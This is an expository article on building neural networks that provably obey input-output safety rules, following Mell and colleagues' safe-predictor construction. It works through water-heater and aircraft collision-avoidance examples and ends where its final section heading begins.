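# Enforcing hard input-output specifications on learned models

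## What it means to enforce an input-output specification

An input-output specification is a list of rules about what a function may return. Each rule has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output must lie in that set". In ordinary software, a programmer can enforce such a rule with a line of code. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so there is no obvious line to write, and engineers who want to use one in a car or an aircraft need another way to enforce the rule. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* that the rules may come from the laws of physics, safety requirements or expert knowledge of the problem. Their construction, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, produces a model that obeys its rules even before training.

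### Models, rules and convex sets

A learned model is a function F with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually a neural network, in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights start out random. Training runs the network on examples, computes a measure of its error (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. This procedure includes no rule about the network's behavior unless someone adds one.

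A water heater might learn from a household's habits how hot to make the tap water. Its inputs are the hour, the season, the requested temperature and whether the child lock is on. The manufacturer wants the water to be between 30 and 43 °C whenever the child lock is on. In symbols, this rule is x ∈ A ⇒ F(x) ∈ B, where the constraint region A contains every input with the lock on and the permitted set B is the interval from 30 to 43. The rule doesn't restrict the temperature when the lock is off.

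The same form covers aircraft collision avoidance systems, which score each instruction they could give the pilot (an advisory) and issue the one with the highest score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest as a typical requirement that the system should always alert when another aircraft is nearby. Here A contains all situations with another aircraft within some distance, and B contains all lists of scores in which "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score.

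Mell and colleagues blend several models by a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They therefore require every permitted set B to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Any convex combination of points in a convex set is also in the set. The heater's interval is convex, so 34 and 42 °C with weights 0.25 and 0.75 average to 8.5 + 31.5 = 40 °C, which is in the interval, as it would be with any other choice of weights. Now suppose that a rule for the storage tank allows water below 20 °C or above 60 °C but nothing between, because bacteria thrive in lukewarm water. Two models might output 15 and 65 °C, which are both permitted, but their equal-weight average is 40 °C, which is forbidden.

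### Why good average accuracy does not establish a rule

A model can satisfy its specification without being accurate, and vice versa. A heater that always delivers 38 °C satisfies the child-lock rule but ignores what temperature the household wants. If it instead matched the household's wishes 99.9 percent of the time, it could still break the rule, because all of its errors may occur while the lock is on. Mell and colleagues measured both quantities on an ordinary network that imitates VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system. The network was 96.87 percent accurate, and on 0.22 percent of inputs, about one in 450, it issued an advisory that the safety rule forbids.

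More testing does not close the gap. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove this for claims such as "the output stays at or below zero throughout this region", which they use to check whether an edit has removed a skill from a network. Suppose a tester queries a network at finitely many points, sees only the outputs, and follows a fixed procedure without any randomness. The test points always leave a gap somewhere. Three ReLU units can place a narrow bump inside it:

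tent(x) = β · [ReLU(x − (c − w)) − 2 · ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − (c + w))]

This function rises from zero at c − w to a peak of βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w and stays there. A network with the bump gives the same outputs on the tested inputs as one without it, so the tester has to approve both or neither. In one demonstration, a network passed at all 40,401 points of a grid and at 300 random inputs, but violated the specification in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points 0.002 apart.

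That network is contrived. To see whether ordinary training produces such pockets, Uddin and colleagues searched 80 trained models for each number of inputs. They found none with two or three inputs and three cases with four or five, so such pockets do occur in small trained models, but rarely. Their theorem also doesn't cover testers who draw inputs at random, which supports a different conclusion. Three million independent draws without a failure give 95 percent confidence that failures make up less than about a millionth of the distribution sampled. That doesn't show that a requirement holds for every input, and the situations an aircraft in trouble encounters are not randomly sampled.

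### Penalise, verify, repair or build in

The cheapest response to a rule is a penalty in the loss. During training, an output of 47 °C with the lock on costs the model extra. This makes the rule a soft constraint, one that the model can break at a price. Say the household's records contain one case with the lock on, in which someone asked for 50 °C. With a squared error and a squared penalty of strength λ, training looks for the output y (above 43) that minimises

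(y − 50)² + λ(y − 43)²

The minimum is at y = (50 + 43λ)/(1 + λ), which is 43.7 °C for λ = 9 and 43.07 °C for λ = 99. No finite λ brings it down to 43. Other penalty formulas can reach the limit exactly, but only at the examples where training applies them, so a penalty alone does not guarantee that the model meets the limit on other inputs. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the same point about physics-informed neural networks, which penalise departures from a physical equation. Nothing ensures that the equation holds everywhere, in training or in use.

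Verification mathematically checks a network after training, without changing how it is trained. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns points if it proves the property for all inputs in the region or produces a valid counterexample, and none if it runs out of time. There is no guarantee until the proof is complete, and it covers only the weights that the tool examined. A counterexample shows that the network is faulty but does not repair it, which Mell and colleagues give as their reason for seeking another approach.

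When a network violates its specification, somebody can try to repair it. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool called NNrepair, which adds constraints that express the correct behaviour and passes them to an off-the-shelf solver. Repair is difficult because one weight affects the answers to many inputs. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports a scripted repair that fixed the broken rule in all 18 networks it was tried on, but in six of them it also turned correct decisions into wrong ones, for up to 5,074 requests. Further training on the networks' original schedule did better and repaired all 18 in about three seconds a run. Some edits by a language model relied on weights so large that the edits failed when the computer used 16-bit numbers. A repaired network therefore needs to be checked again, and it has a hard guarantee only if that check succeeds.

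The last response is to build the model so that no setting of its weights can break the rule, which makes the rule a hard constraint. For the heater this takes one formula. Let g(x) be whatever number the network produces and let σ be a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the lock on, the heater delivers

F(x) = 30 + 13 · σ(g(x))

The water comes out between 30 and 43 °C even if the weights are random, half-trained or corrupted, so the guarantee holds before training begins. It doesn't ensure quality, since an untrained heater meets the specification but is otherwise useless.

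An engineer could also attach the formula to a network trained without it, and the rule would hold from then on. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAffNet* that such corrections can give worse answers than necessary, and they instead build the constraint into the network as a trainable layer. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) also keeps its enforcement step active during training, so that the weights adapt to it. The heater is an easy case because its lock is either on or off and the model can switch abruptly between formulas. If an input can gradually cross the edge of a constraint region, as an approaching aircraft does, an abrupt switch makes the output jump, and a smooth model takes more work to design.

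A guarantee that holds before and during training matters most when the model acts while it learns. If the heater updates its weights every night, each update produces a new function that the previous proof doesn't cover. Proofs can also be slow. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) needed 11 hours on nine parallel threads to check nine small networks against one safety property. A system that updates every few minutes could not wait that long. Mell and colleagues have this kind of online learning in mind, where a system must never violate its constraints at any point in its operation. The early guarantee is much less useful for a network that trains once in a laboratory and then never changes, because a proof after training would serve as well, provided that the tool finds one.

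### Region rules and local robustness

Researchers often mention input-output rules together with local robustness, and the two are easy to confuse. Local robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the output much. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the exact requirement is that every x within a distance ε of a given input x₀ receive the same class as x₀. This property is desirable because neural networks often lack it, and a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can change the answer.

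Formally, local robustness is like any other input-output rule, with A as a small neighbourhood of x₀ and B as the set of outputs that favour the expected class. Ladner and colleagues use a single format for robustness and safety constraints. In practice, robustness checks and region rules differ considerably in what they cover. Checking an image classifier's robustness on 100 images covers only the 100 small neighbourhoods around those images, whereas a region rule covers a whole range of situations that an engineer has specified in advance, whether or not any example falls there.

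Neither robustness nor obedience to region rules implies the other. A collision avoidance system that outputs "climb" for every input is perfectly robust, but it outputs "climb" even when that would cause a collision with an aircraft overhead. A heater can obey the child-lock rule and still not be robust, if its output jumps between 31 and 42 °C when the requested temperature changes by 0.01 °C. Mell and colleagues enforce region rules and leave robustness to future work.

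### ACAS X and its lookup tables

Aircraft collision avoidance has become the standard test case for these methods. Large airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic is a large set of if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS raises many nuisance alerts in crowded airspace, and that changing any one rule can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. Its successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, for large aircraft, issues vertical advisories such as "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also tell the aircraft to turn.

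ACAS X replaces the if-then rules with a table of scores. The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. They attach a large penalty to a collision and small ones to alerts and reversals, then compute the scores by dynamic programming, starting from the moment of the possible collision and working backwards:

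Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward or penalty, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is taken over the advisories in each one. In flight, the computer looks up the stored scores for several possible current states, because its sensors are imprecise, then averages them and issues the advisory with the highest average.

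The problem is the size of the table. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu describes an encounter by seven variables: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory. On the already reduced grid that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen used, this gives 120 million states and, with five advisories each, 600 million numbers. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes, and the horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after a reduction by a factor of about 180. A working system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but the latest variants of one current flight management computer have 512 MB.

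Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table, and it took up 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02 percent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million states, partly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a slight numerical error swaps them. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. A loss that penalized errors more heavily when they could change the order of the scores raised this to between 90 and 94 percent.

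Jumps in the table also cause errors, because a network of this type is a continuous function and smooths them over. The table contained a band of states in which a penalty lowered the "clear of conflict" score. Far from the intruder, that score was about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it, and the network reproduced the band badly. The remedy was to remove the penalty from the training data and add it back to the network's output with an explicit formula.

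Despite its errors, the single large network did better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision (an intruder within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was 1.272 in 10,000 with the network and 1.546 in 10,000 with the table. But that network ran fifty times slower than the table, and a faster set of 45 small networks at first had near mid-air collisions about a quarter more often than an updated version of the table. After the change to the penalty and a further adjustment to the training, the small networks did slightly better than the updated table, at 1.451 against 1.472 in 10,000.

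These are averages over simulated flights, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The VerticalCAS networks, for example, looked like a smooth copy of their table, but a verification tool later found 3,957 inputs at which they issued an advisory that could make a collision unavoidable, although a safer advisory was available.

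## Constrained predictors for each compatible set of constraints

The heater's child-lock formula has two parts, and Mell and colleagues propose building constrained predictors in the same way. An ordinary network g takes the input x and produces m numbers, which can be anything at all. A fixed function h then turns any m numbers into a point of the permitted set B:

G(x) = h(g(x)), where h(z) ∈ B for every z

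All the trainable weights are in g, so training cannot move the output out of B. The proof of safety concerns only h, usually a one-line formula, so g can be as large and opaque as the designer likes. h also needs a derivative almost everywhere, because training passes the error back through it. And h should reach all of B, or very nearly all, so that it doesn't rule out permitted answers.

### A scaled sigmoid for an interval

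For an interval from a to b, the heater's formula becomes

h(z) = a + (b − a) · σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies this formula separately to each output in a list. The formula therefore also covers a box, where each output has its own limits, and needs one free number per output. If a rule has only a lower limit, such as "the output must be positive", the function log(1 + e^z) serves the same purpose.

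The sigmoid has a cost near the edge of the interval. Its derivative, written in terms of the output y, is

h′(z) = (y − a)(b − y)/(b − a)

For the heater, with a = 30 and b = 43, the output changes by 3.25 °C per unit of z at the midpoint of 36.5 °C, by 0.1 °C at 42.9 °C, and by only 0.01 °C at 42.99 °C. Close to the bound, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. If a household wants exactly 43 °C, the model's output approaches 43 °C more and more slowly and never reaches it. The small gradient is also a problem if the starting weights put the output at 42.99 °C when the right answer is 35 °C, because training then gets very little signal to correct the error.

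In exact arithmetic the output never reaches the limits, but in 32-bit arithmetic σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z reaches about 17, and the output can then equal b. This matters only if the rule excludes b, in which case the designer should use a slightly smaller interval.

*Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025), which predicts scientific parameters with known plausible ranges, instead uses a "hard" sigmoid, which is a straight line for z between −3 and 3 and stays at the limit beyond those values. The heater's slope would be 13/6 (about 2.17) °C per unit everywhere inside the interval, and the output could reach exactly 30 and 43 °C. But the gradient is zero beyond ±3, so an example there provides no training signal. ScIReN adds a loss term that pushes z away from the flat parts.

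*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes the same trade-off for convex sets in general. A map that sends many raw outputs to one boundary point erases the part of the gradient that would move the output off that point, a problem the paper calls gradient saturation. A one-to-one map into the interior avoids this, but when the best answer is on the boundary, the raw output has to grow without limit to approach it. For example, if something keeps the heater's z below 5, the water never gets hotter than 42.91 °C. A smooth one-to-one map can still have weak gradients, since any such map that squeezes the whole number line into a finite interval has to become nearly flat somewhere.

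### Softmax weights over the corners of a polytope

A rule can also tie several outputs together, so that the permitted set is not a box. If the rule consists of linear inequalities and the set is bounded, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a pyramid. Every point of a polytope is a convex combination of its corners v₁, …, v_M. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, use this fact in a design called ConstraintNet. The network produces one free number per corner, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

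h(z) = p₁v₁ + … + p_M v_M, with p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_M))

The weights are positive and sum to 1 for every z, so the output is always in the polytope. With two corners, p₁ equals σ(z₁ − z₂), and the formula reduces to the scaled sigmoid.

The paper's example is a network that locates the eyes and nose in a photograph. One rule requires the left eye to be to the left of the right eye and both to be inside a frame around the face. If the frame is 100 pixels wide, the permitted pairs of horizontal positions form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 100). For z = (0, 0, 0), each corner has weight 1/3, which puts the eyes at 33.3 and 66.7. For z = (0, 2, 0), the weights are 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107, which puts the eyes at 10.7 and 89.3. No choice of z can swap them. Another rule requires both eyes to be above the nose, which confines the three vertical positions to a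 pyramid with five corners. The paper works out these designs but reports no measurements of their performance.

The gradient follows from the derivative of the softmax, which *ShortListing Model* (2025) gives as p_i(δ_ik − p_k), where δ_ik is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the corners and adding up gives

∂y/∂z_k = p_k (v_k − y)

Raising z_k moves the output towards corner k, but only in proportion to the weight that corner already has. Suppose the corner (0, 100) has a weight of only 0.001, so that the two eyes almost coincide, at 49.95 and 50.05. Raising that corner's raw number moves each eye away from the other at only 0.05 pixels per unit, while raising the raw number of (100, 100) shifts both eyes together at about 25 pixels per unit. Near a side of the polytope, then, the output still moves freely along the side but hardly away from it. Near a corner it hardly moves at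 all, because it is already almost at that corner and the other corners have almost no weight.

Gradients can be weak from the start when a polytope has many corners, because each corner begins with a small weight (about 0.001 for a thousand corners). *ShortListing Model*, which uses softmax to generate discrete data, attributes training that stalls early on to uniformly small weights of this kind.

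This kind of layer has some experimental support in control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright. It chose each torque as a softmax-weighted average of the two ends of the safe range of torques. The controller stayed within the angle limit throughout training, and early on it earned more reward than an ordinary network with a penalty for leaving the safe range of angles. The ordinary network also became safe by the end, since the reward already favoured small angles, so the constrained controller's advantage on this task was limited to the training period.

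### When there are too many corners

A box with 20 outputs has 40 sides and over a million corners. Separate sigmoids handle the box with 20 free numbers, but other polytopes need a different shortcut. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, start from one known point p inside the set:

h(r, s) = p + σ(s) · ᾱ · r

The network outputs a direction r and a number s, and ᾱ is the longest step from p along r that stays inside B. An inequality a·y ≤ b allows a step of up to (b − a·p)/(a·r) if a·r > 0, and any step otherwise, so ᾱ is the smallest of these limits. The computation needed to find ᾱ grows with the number of outputs times the number of inequalities, and it doesn't require listing the corners of B.

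Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023) compared a similar method, *RAYEN*, with softmax weights over corners. Both methods planned robot trajectories described by 16 numbers, subject to 168 inequalities and six equations. The corner method needed 1,869,847 parameters and RAYEN 9,482. On new problems of the kind used in training, the average objective value was 1.4 percent above the optimum for the corner method and 0.75 percent for RAYEN. When a step would cross the boundary, RAYEN stops it there, so it has exactly the saturation that Schneider and Kuhn warn about, but this did not ruin training on this task. The softmax remains attractive for polytopes with few corners. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (2024) offers both kinds of layer and recommends the inequality-based layer only when there are far more corners than inequalities.

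The general recipe G = h∘g also works for non-convex sets. Brosowsky and colleagues also confine a point to a sector of a circle, using one sigmoid for the radius and another for the angle. This map still works when the sector is wider than 180 degrees and therefore not convex. Mell and colleagues need convexity for the next step, where they blend several predictors.

### Overlap patterns

With several constraints, different inputs fall under different combinations of rules. For constraints (A₁, B₁), …, (A_c, B_c), Mell and colleagues record the combination as a string b of c zeros and ones, here called the overlap pattern. The inputs with pattern b form the set

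O_b = {x : x ∈ A_i if b_i = 1, and x ∉ A_i if b_i = 0, for every i}

With three constraints, O₁₀₁ contains the inputs that are in A₁ and A₃ but not in A₂. Every input has exactly one pattern, so these sets divide the input space into pieces that don't overlap. Each pattern that occurs gets its own constrained predictor, whose outputs always lie in the intersection of the permitted sets for the constraints marked with a 1.

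Mell and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs and one output. The output must be between 0.7 and 1 when the input is in A₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 when it is in A₂, and the two regions overlap. With scaled sigmoids, the four predictors could look like this:

| Pattern | Where it applies | Permitted outputs | Constrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | outside both regions | any number | g₀₀(x) |
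| 10 | in A₁ only | (0.7, 1) | 0.7 + 0.3 · σ(g₁₀(x)) |
| 01 | in A₂ only | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 + 0.3 · σ(g₀₁(x)) |
| 11 | in both regions | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.7 + 0.1 · σ(g₁₁(x)) |

The predictor in the last row is needed where both rules apply, because averaging the predictors for A₁ and A₂ can break a rule. If they output 0.98 and 0.75, for example, each value obeys its own rule, but the average of 0.865 breaks the second. Using the predictor for (0.7, 0.8) everywhere would obey both rules but would force the output into that narrow band even where no rule applies. In the experiment, an ordinary network trained on the same task broke the rules at some points in both regions.

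Each predictor accepts every input, including those outside its own piece. This matters because the safe predictor mixes the outputs of several constrained predictors near the edge of a region to avoid a jump in its own output.

### Compatible and contradictory constraints

A group of constraints is compatible if its permitted sets have at least one output in common. For the construction to work, every group that applies together at some input must be compatible:

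if O_b is not empty, then the intersection of all B_i with b_i = 1 is not empty

Each predictor's outputs must come from a non-empty set, although Mell and colleagues phrase this condition as a non-empty "domain".

The heater's constraints can easily become contradictory. Suppose the manufacturer adds a hygiene rule that the tap water must be at least 60 °C between two and three in the morning to disinfect the pipes. If someone leaves the child lock on overnight, the water must then be at most 43 °C and at least 60 °C at the same time. No function can satisfy both rules, so the fault is in the specification. The manufacturer has to decide which rule takes priority, for instance by limiting the hygiene rule to times when the lock is off. The permitted sets still have no output in common, but the constraint regions no longer share any input, so the contradiction disappears.

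Checking pairs of rules is not always enough. Say the heater has two heating elements and must follow three rules: the first element draws at least 1 kW, the second draws at least 1 kW, and together they draw at most 1.5 kW. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three are not. Helly's theorem limits how many rules must be checked together. If finitely many convex sets in n dimensions have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them already have no point in common. For a model with a single output, checking every pair therefore finds all contradictions.

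### Finding conflicts before training

When the regions and permitted sets are polytopes, a computer can do these checks with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. To intersect several polytopes, one simply puts all their inequalities into a single list. (Finding the corners of the intersection can be expensive, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so a predictor based on softmax may need a longer calculation here.) If the list consists of inequalities a_j·y ≤ b_j, the program is

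maximise ε subject to a_j·y + ε ≤ b_j for every j, and ε ≤ 0.5

Here ε is the slack in the tightest inequality. Tordesillas and colleagues use a program of this form to find an interior point for RAYEN, and the limit of 0.5 keeps ε finite when the set is unbounded. They require ε to be at least zero. If ε may also be negative, the program always has a solution. A positive ε then means that the sets share a point that satisfies every inequality with slack, zero means that they only touch, and a negative ε means that they have no point in common.

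For the two intervals (0.7, 1) and (0.5, 0.8), the best value is ε = 0.05 at y = 0.75, so the constraints are compatible. For the heater's two temperature rules, the best value is ε = −8.5, which is minus half the 17 °C gap between 43 and 60 °C, so the rules are incompatible. If the best value is exactly zero, compatibility depends on whether the rules include their endpoints. For example, suppose one rule permits 30 to 43 °C and another permits 43 to 60 °C. If both include their endpoints, 43 °C satisfies both, and the predictor for the overlap is a constant. If they exclude their endpoints, the rules contradict each other.

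The same program, with x in place of y, shows whether constraint regions share an input. Only groups that do can cause a contradiction, so if A₁ and A₂ don't overlap, the search can skip that pair and every larger group that contains both. With 20 rules and one output, 190 pairs are left to check, and each requires solving at most two small programs.

Deciding whether a pattern such as 10 occurs takes more work, because the pattern also requires the input to be outside A₂, and the outside of a polytope isn't convex. One can check, for each side of A₂, whether some point of A₁ lies beyond it. With several excluded regions, one has to check combinations of sides, one from each region, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added region. If a designer mistakenly keeps a predictor for a pattern that never occurs, the model has some unnecessary weights, but the guarantee still holds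 because the predictor obeys the rules in its pattern.

These checks rely on the regions having flat sides. For other convex sets, a more general convex program can replace the linear one. For regions of arbitrary shape, no comparable method always gives an answer efficiently.

### How many predictors are necessary

With c constraints there are 2^c possible patterns. Ten constraints could therefore require up to about a thousand predictors, which may be tolerable, but 20 could require about a million, which is not. Mell and colleagues acknowledge this worst case and expect most patterns to be empty in real applications, but they don't derive a bound. A bound is easy to derive if the constraint regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

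Take a single input first. Each constraint region is then an interval with two endpoints, so c intervals have at most 2c endpoints, which cut the line into at most 2c + 1 pieces. Nothing starts or stops within a piece, so all its points have the same pattern. With d inputs, each of the d axes has at most 2c + 1 pieces, and together they divide the space into at most (2c + 1)^d grid cells. The pattern is constant in each cell. The number k of patterns that occur therefore satisfies

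k ≤ (2c + 1)^d

This argument does not cover points on the cuts. If no two endpoints on an axis coincide (the boxes are in "general position"), a point on a cut has the same pattern as an adjacent cell. If one box ends exactly where another begins, the points on the shared edge belong to both boxes, even though no cell lies in both. Such an edge can add a pattern that the bound misses, and the two rules must be compatible there.

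| Constraints c | All patterns, 2^c | Bound for 1 input | Bound for 2 inputs | Bound for 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 | 441 | 9,261 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 41 | 1,681 | 68,921 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 61 | 3,721 | 226,981 |

The smaller of the two limits applies, so the grid bound doesn't help with ten rules and three inputs. It is also loose, because many cells can have the same pattern. Two overlapping boxes in the plane produce up to 25 cells but never more than four patterns. In the aircraft experiment, which has rules for nine advisories, 30 predictors were enough.

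For a fixed number of inputs, the bound grows as a power of c, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In high dimensions, the worst case can occur. For example, if a machine has 20 independent switches and each one activates its own rule, all 1,048,576 patterns of active rules are possible. The construction therefore suits problems with few inputs, or with rules that seldom apply together.

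### Sharing the early layers

Mell and colleagues let the predictors share their early layers, but give each one its own final layers and its own map h. Sharing layers doesn't affect the guarantee, because h turns whatever numbers it receives into a permitted output.

In the example with two rules, the four predictors share two hidden layers of 20 units, and each adds its own hidden layer of 20 units and an output layer. Including each unit's constant term, the shared part has 480 parameters and each predictor adds 441, for a total of 2,244. Four separate networks of the same depth would have 3,684. The ordinary network in the comparison has 501, so the safe model is more than four times as large. As the number of patterns grows, the separate final layers account for nearly all of the parameters, and the total grows with k despite the sharing.

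The predictors could even share everything except h, but this makes the function harder to learn. Suppose the correct output at some point is 0.75. To produce it, the predictor for (0.7, 1) needs a raw number of −1.61, the one for (0.7, 0.8) needs 0, and the one for (0.5, 0.8) needs +1.61, so no single shared number is right for all three. ConstraintNet has the same difficulty because it uses one network for many permitted sets, and Brosowsky and colleagues address it by giving the network a description of the current permitted set as an extra input. With separate final layers, each predictor can instead learn the raw numbers that suit its own interval.

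Sharing layers may also help when the region where both rules apply contains too few training examples to train a whole network, because the shared layers also learn from all the other examples. Mell and colleagues did not compare shared with separate layers, so it is unclear how much sharing improves accuracy.

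## Combining the predictors without breaking a constraint

Mell and colleagues fade from one predictor to another. Using only the constrained predictor for the input's overlap pattern would also satisfy every constraint, but the output would jump at the edges of the regions. The whole fade takes place outside the constraint region, so the constraint already applies in full at the region's edge.

### Proximity functions and weights

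Each constraint region A_i has a proximity function ς_i, which is 0 inside the region and rises towards 1 with distance from it. Mell and colleagues use

ς_i(x) = 1 − exp[−(d(x, A_i)/σ₁)^σ₂]

where d(x, A_i) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A_i. The parameter σ₁ is positive and sets the width of the fade: at a distance of σ₁, the function has reached 0.63. The parameter σ₂ is greater than 1 and sets the shape. Because of it, the function starts out flat at the edge of the region. With σ₂ = 1, its slope would jump there from 0 to 1/σ₁ and put a kink in the output. An engineer can choose both numbers or leave them to training. In their experiments, Mell and colleagues learned a separate pair for each region.

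The weight of the predictor with pattern b has one factor per rule, which is ς_i if the pattern has a 0 for that rule and 1 − ς_i if it has a 1:

w_b(x) = Π ς_i(x) [over all i with b_i = 0] · Π (1 − ς_i(x)) [over all i with b_i = 1]

The safe predictor is the weighted average

F(x) = Σ w_b(x) · G_b(x) / Σ w_b(x)

Both sums run over the patterns that occur. If all 2^c patterns occur, the weights add up to 1, because their sum factors into (ς₁ + 1 − ς₁) · … · (ς_c + 1 − ς_c). If the designer leaves out patterns that no input has, the sum can be less than 1, and the division rescales the weights to add up to 1.

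Suppose there is one input x, one output y and one rule, that y ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ 0. Let the unconstrained predictor always return G₀ = −1 and the constrained one G₁ = 0.2, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2. Then F(x) = ς(x) · G₀ + (1 − ς(x)) · G₁.

| x | Distance to the region | Weight of G₀ | Weight of G₁ | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.978 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.779 | −0.065 |
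| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

At x = −2 the rule has almost no effect. At x = −0.5 the rule doesn't apply yet, but the output has already moved most of the way to 0.2. The output turns positive at about x = −0.43 and stays at 0.2 from x = 0 onwards.

With two rules, the weights work the same way. In the earlier example with the intervals (0.7, 1) and (0.5, 0.8), say the input is in A₁ at a point where ς₂ = 0.6. The predictor for A₁ alone then has a weight of 0.6, the predictor for both rules has 0.4, and the other two have 0. If the first two return 0.95 and 0.75, the output is 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87. This is above the 0.8 limit for A₂, which is allowed because the input is outside A₂. As the input approaches A₂, weight shifts to the predictor for both rules, and at the edge the output is 0.75.

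Measuring distance requires a common scale for all the inputs. The heater's inputs include an hour and a temperature, so its designer has to decide how many degrees count as much as one hour. This choice affects the blend but not the guarantee, because the distance inside a region is zero on any scale. The width of the fade also affects the blend. If the child lock is an input that is 1 when on and 0 when off, the distance to the lock's region is 1 whenever the lock is off. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, the child-lock predictor would then have 37 percent of the weight. If it returned 43 °C and the unconstrained predictor returned 60 °C, the water would come out at 53.7 °C with the lock off. Reducing σ₁ to 0.25 would cut the child-lock predictor's share to about a ten-millionth of the total weight.

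### Proof of the guarantee

Mell and colleagues prove that, for every rule i, F(x) is in B_i whenever x is in A_i. The proof treats each rule separately. If x is in A_i, its distance to A_i is zero, so ς_i(x) = 0. Every predictor with b_i = 0, which the designer built without regard to rule i, has ς_i(x) as a factor of its weight, so its weight is exactly zero whatever the other factors are.

The predictors that remain all have b_i = 1, so their outputs lie in B_i. Their weights are nonnegative because they are products of numbers between 0 and 1, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. F(x) is therefore a convex combination of points in B_i, and since B_i is convex, F(x) is in B_i. If x lies in several regions, the same argument applies to each region's rule.

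The proof holds for a region A_i of any shape, including one that is not convex or connected. The distance can be replaced by any formula that is exactly zero throughout the region. If an approximation is slightly positive at some input inside the region, the unconstrained predictor keeps a small weight there, which can be enough to violate the constraint because that predictor's output is unbounded. The exact distance to a box is easy to compute from how far each input variable lies outside its limits, but the distance to a general polytope requires solving a small optimisation problem for each new input. A designer who can only approximate the distance can use a formula that is zero on a slightly larger region certain to contain A_i.

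The guarantee holds after any update that keeps σ₁ and σ₂ in their allowed ranges, because the proof doesn't depend on the exact values of the trained numbers. An update changes the weights of the networks g_b and perhaps σ₁ and σ₂, but the fixed maps h_b still turn any raw numbers into permitted outputs, and ς_i is still zero at distance zero. One way to keep σ₁ and σ₂ in range is to train two unrestricted numbers u and v and set σ₁ = e^u and σ₂ = 1 + e^v.

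The weights also control how much each predictor learns from each input. When the model makes an error at x, each predictor receives a training signal proportional to its share of the weight at x. In the example with one rule, G₀ learns nothing from inputs at or above 0, and G₁ receives 1.8 percent of the signal at x = −2.

The guarantee has one exception in computer arithmetic. If training goes wrong and the unconstrained predictor's output overflows to infinity, multiplying it by a weight of zero gives "not a number" under the standard rules. A program can avoid this by skipping predictors with zero weight.

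Engineers who train networks to solve physical equations use a zero factor in a similar way when the solution must take a known value g on a boundary, such as a fixed temperature at the end of a rod. *Exact imposition of boundary conditions with distance functions* (2021) uses expressions of the form g + φ · N, where N is the network's output and φ is an approximate distance to the boundary. Because φ is zero on the boundary, the solution equals g there for any network. This method fixes an exact value on a boundary, whereas the safe predictor confines the output to a set throughout a region.

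### Why an ordinary mixture of experts gives no guarantee

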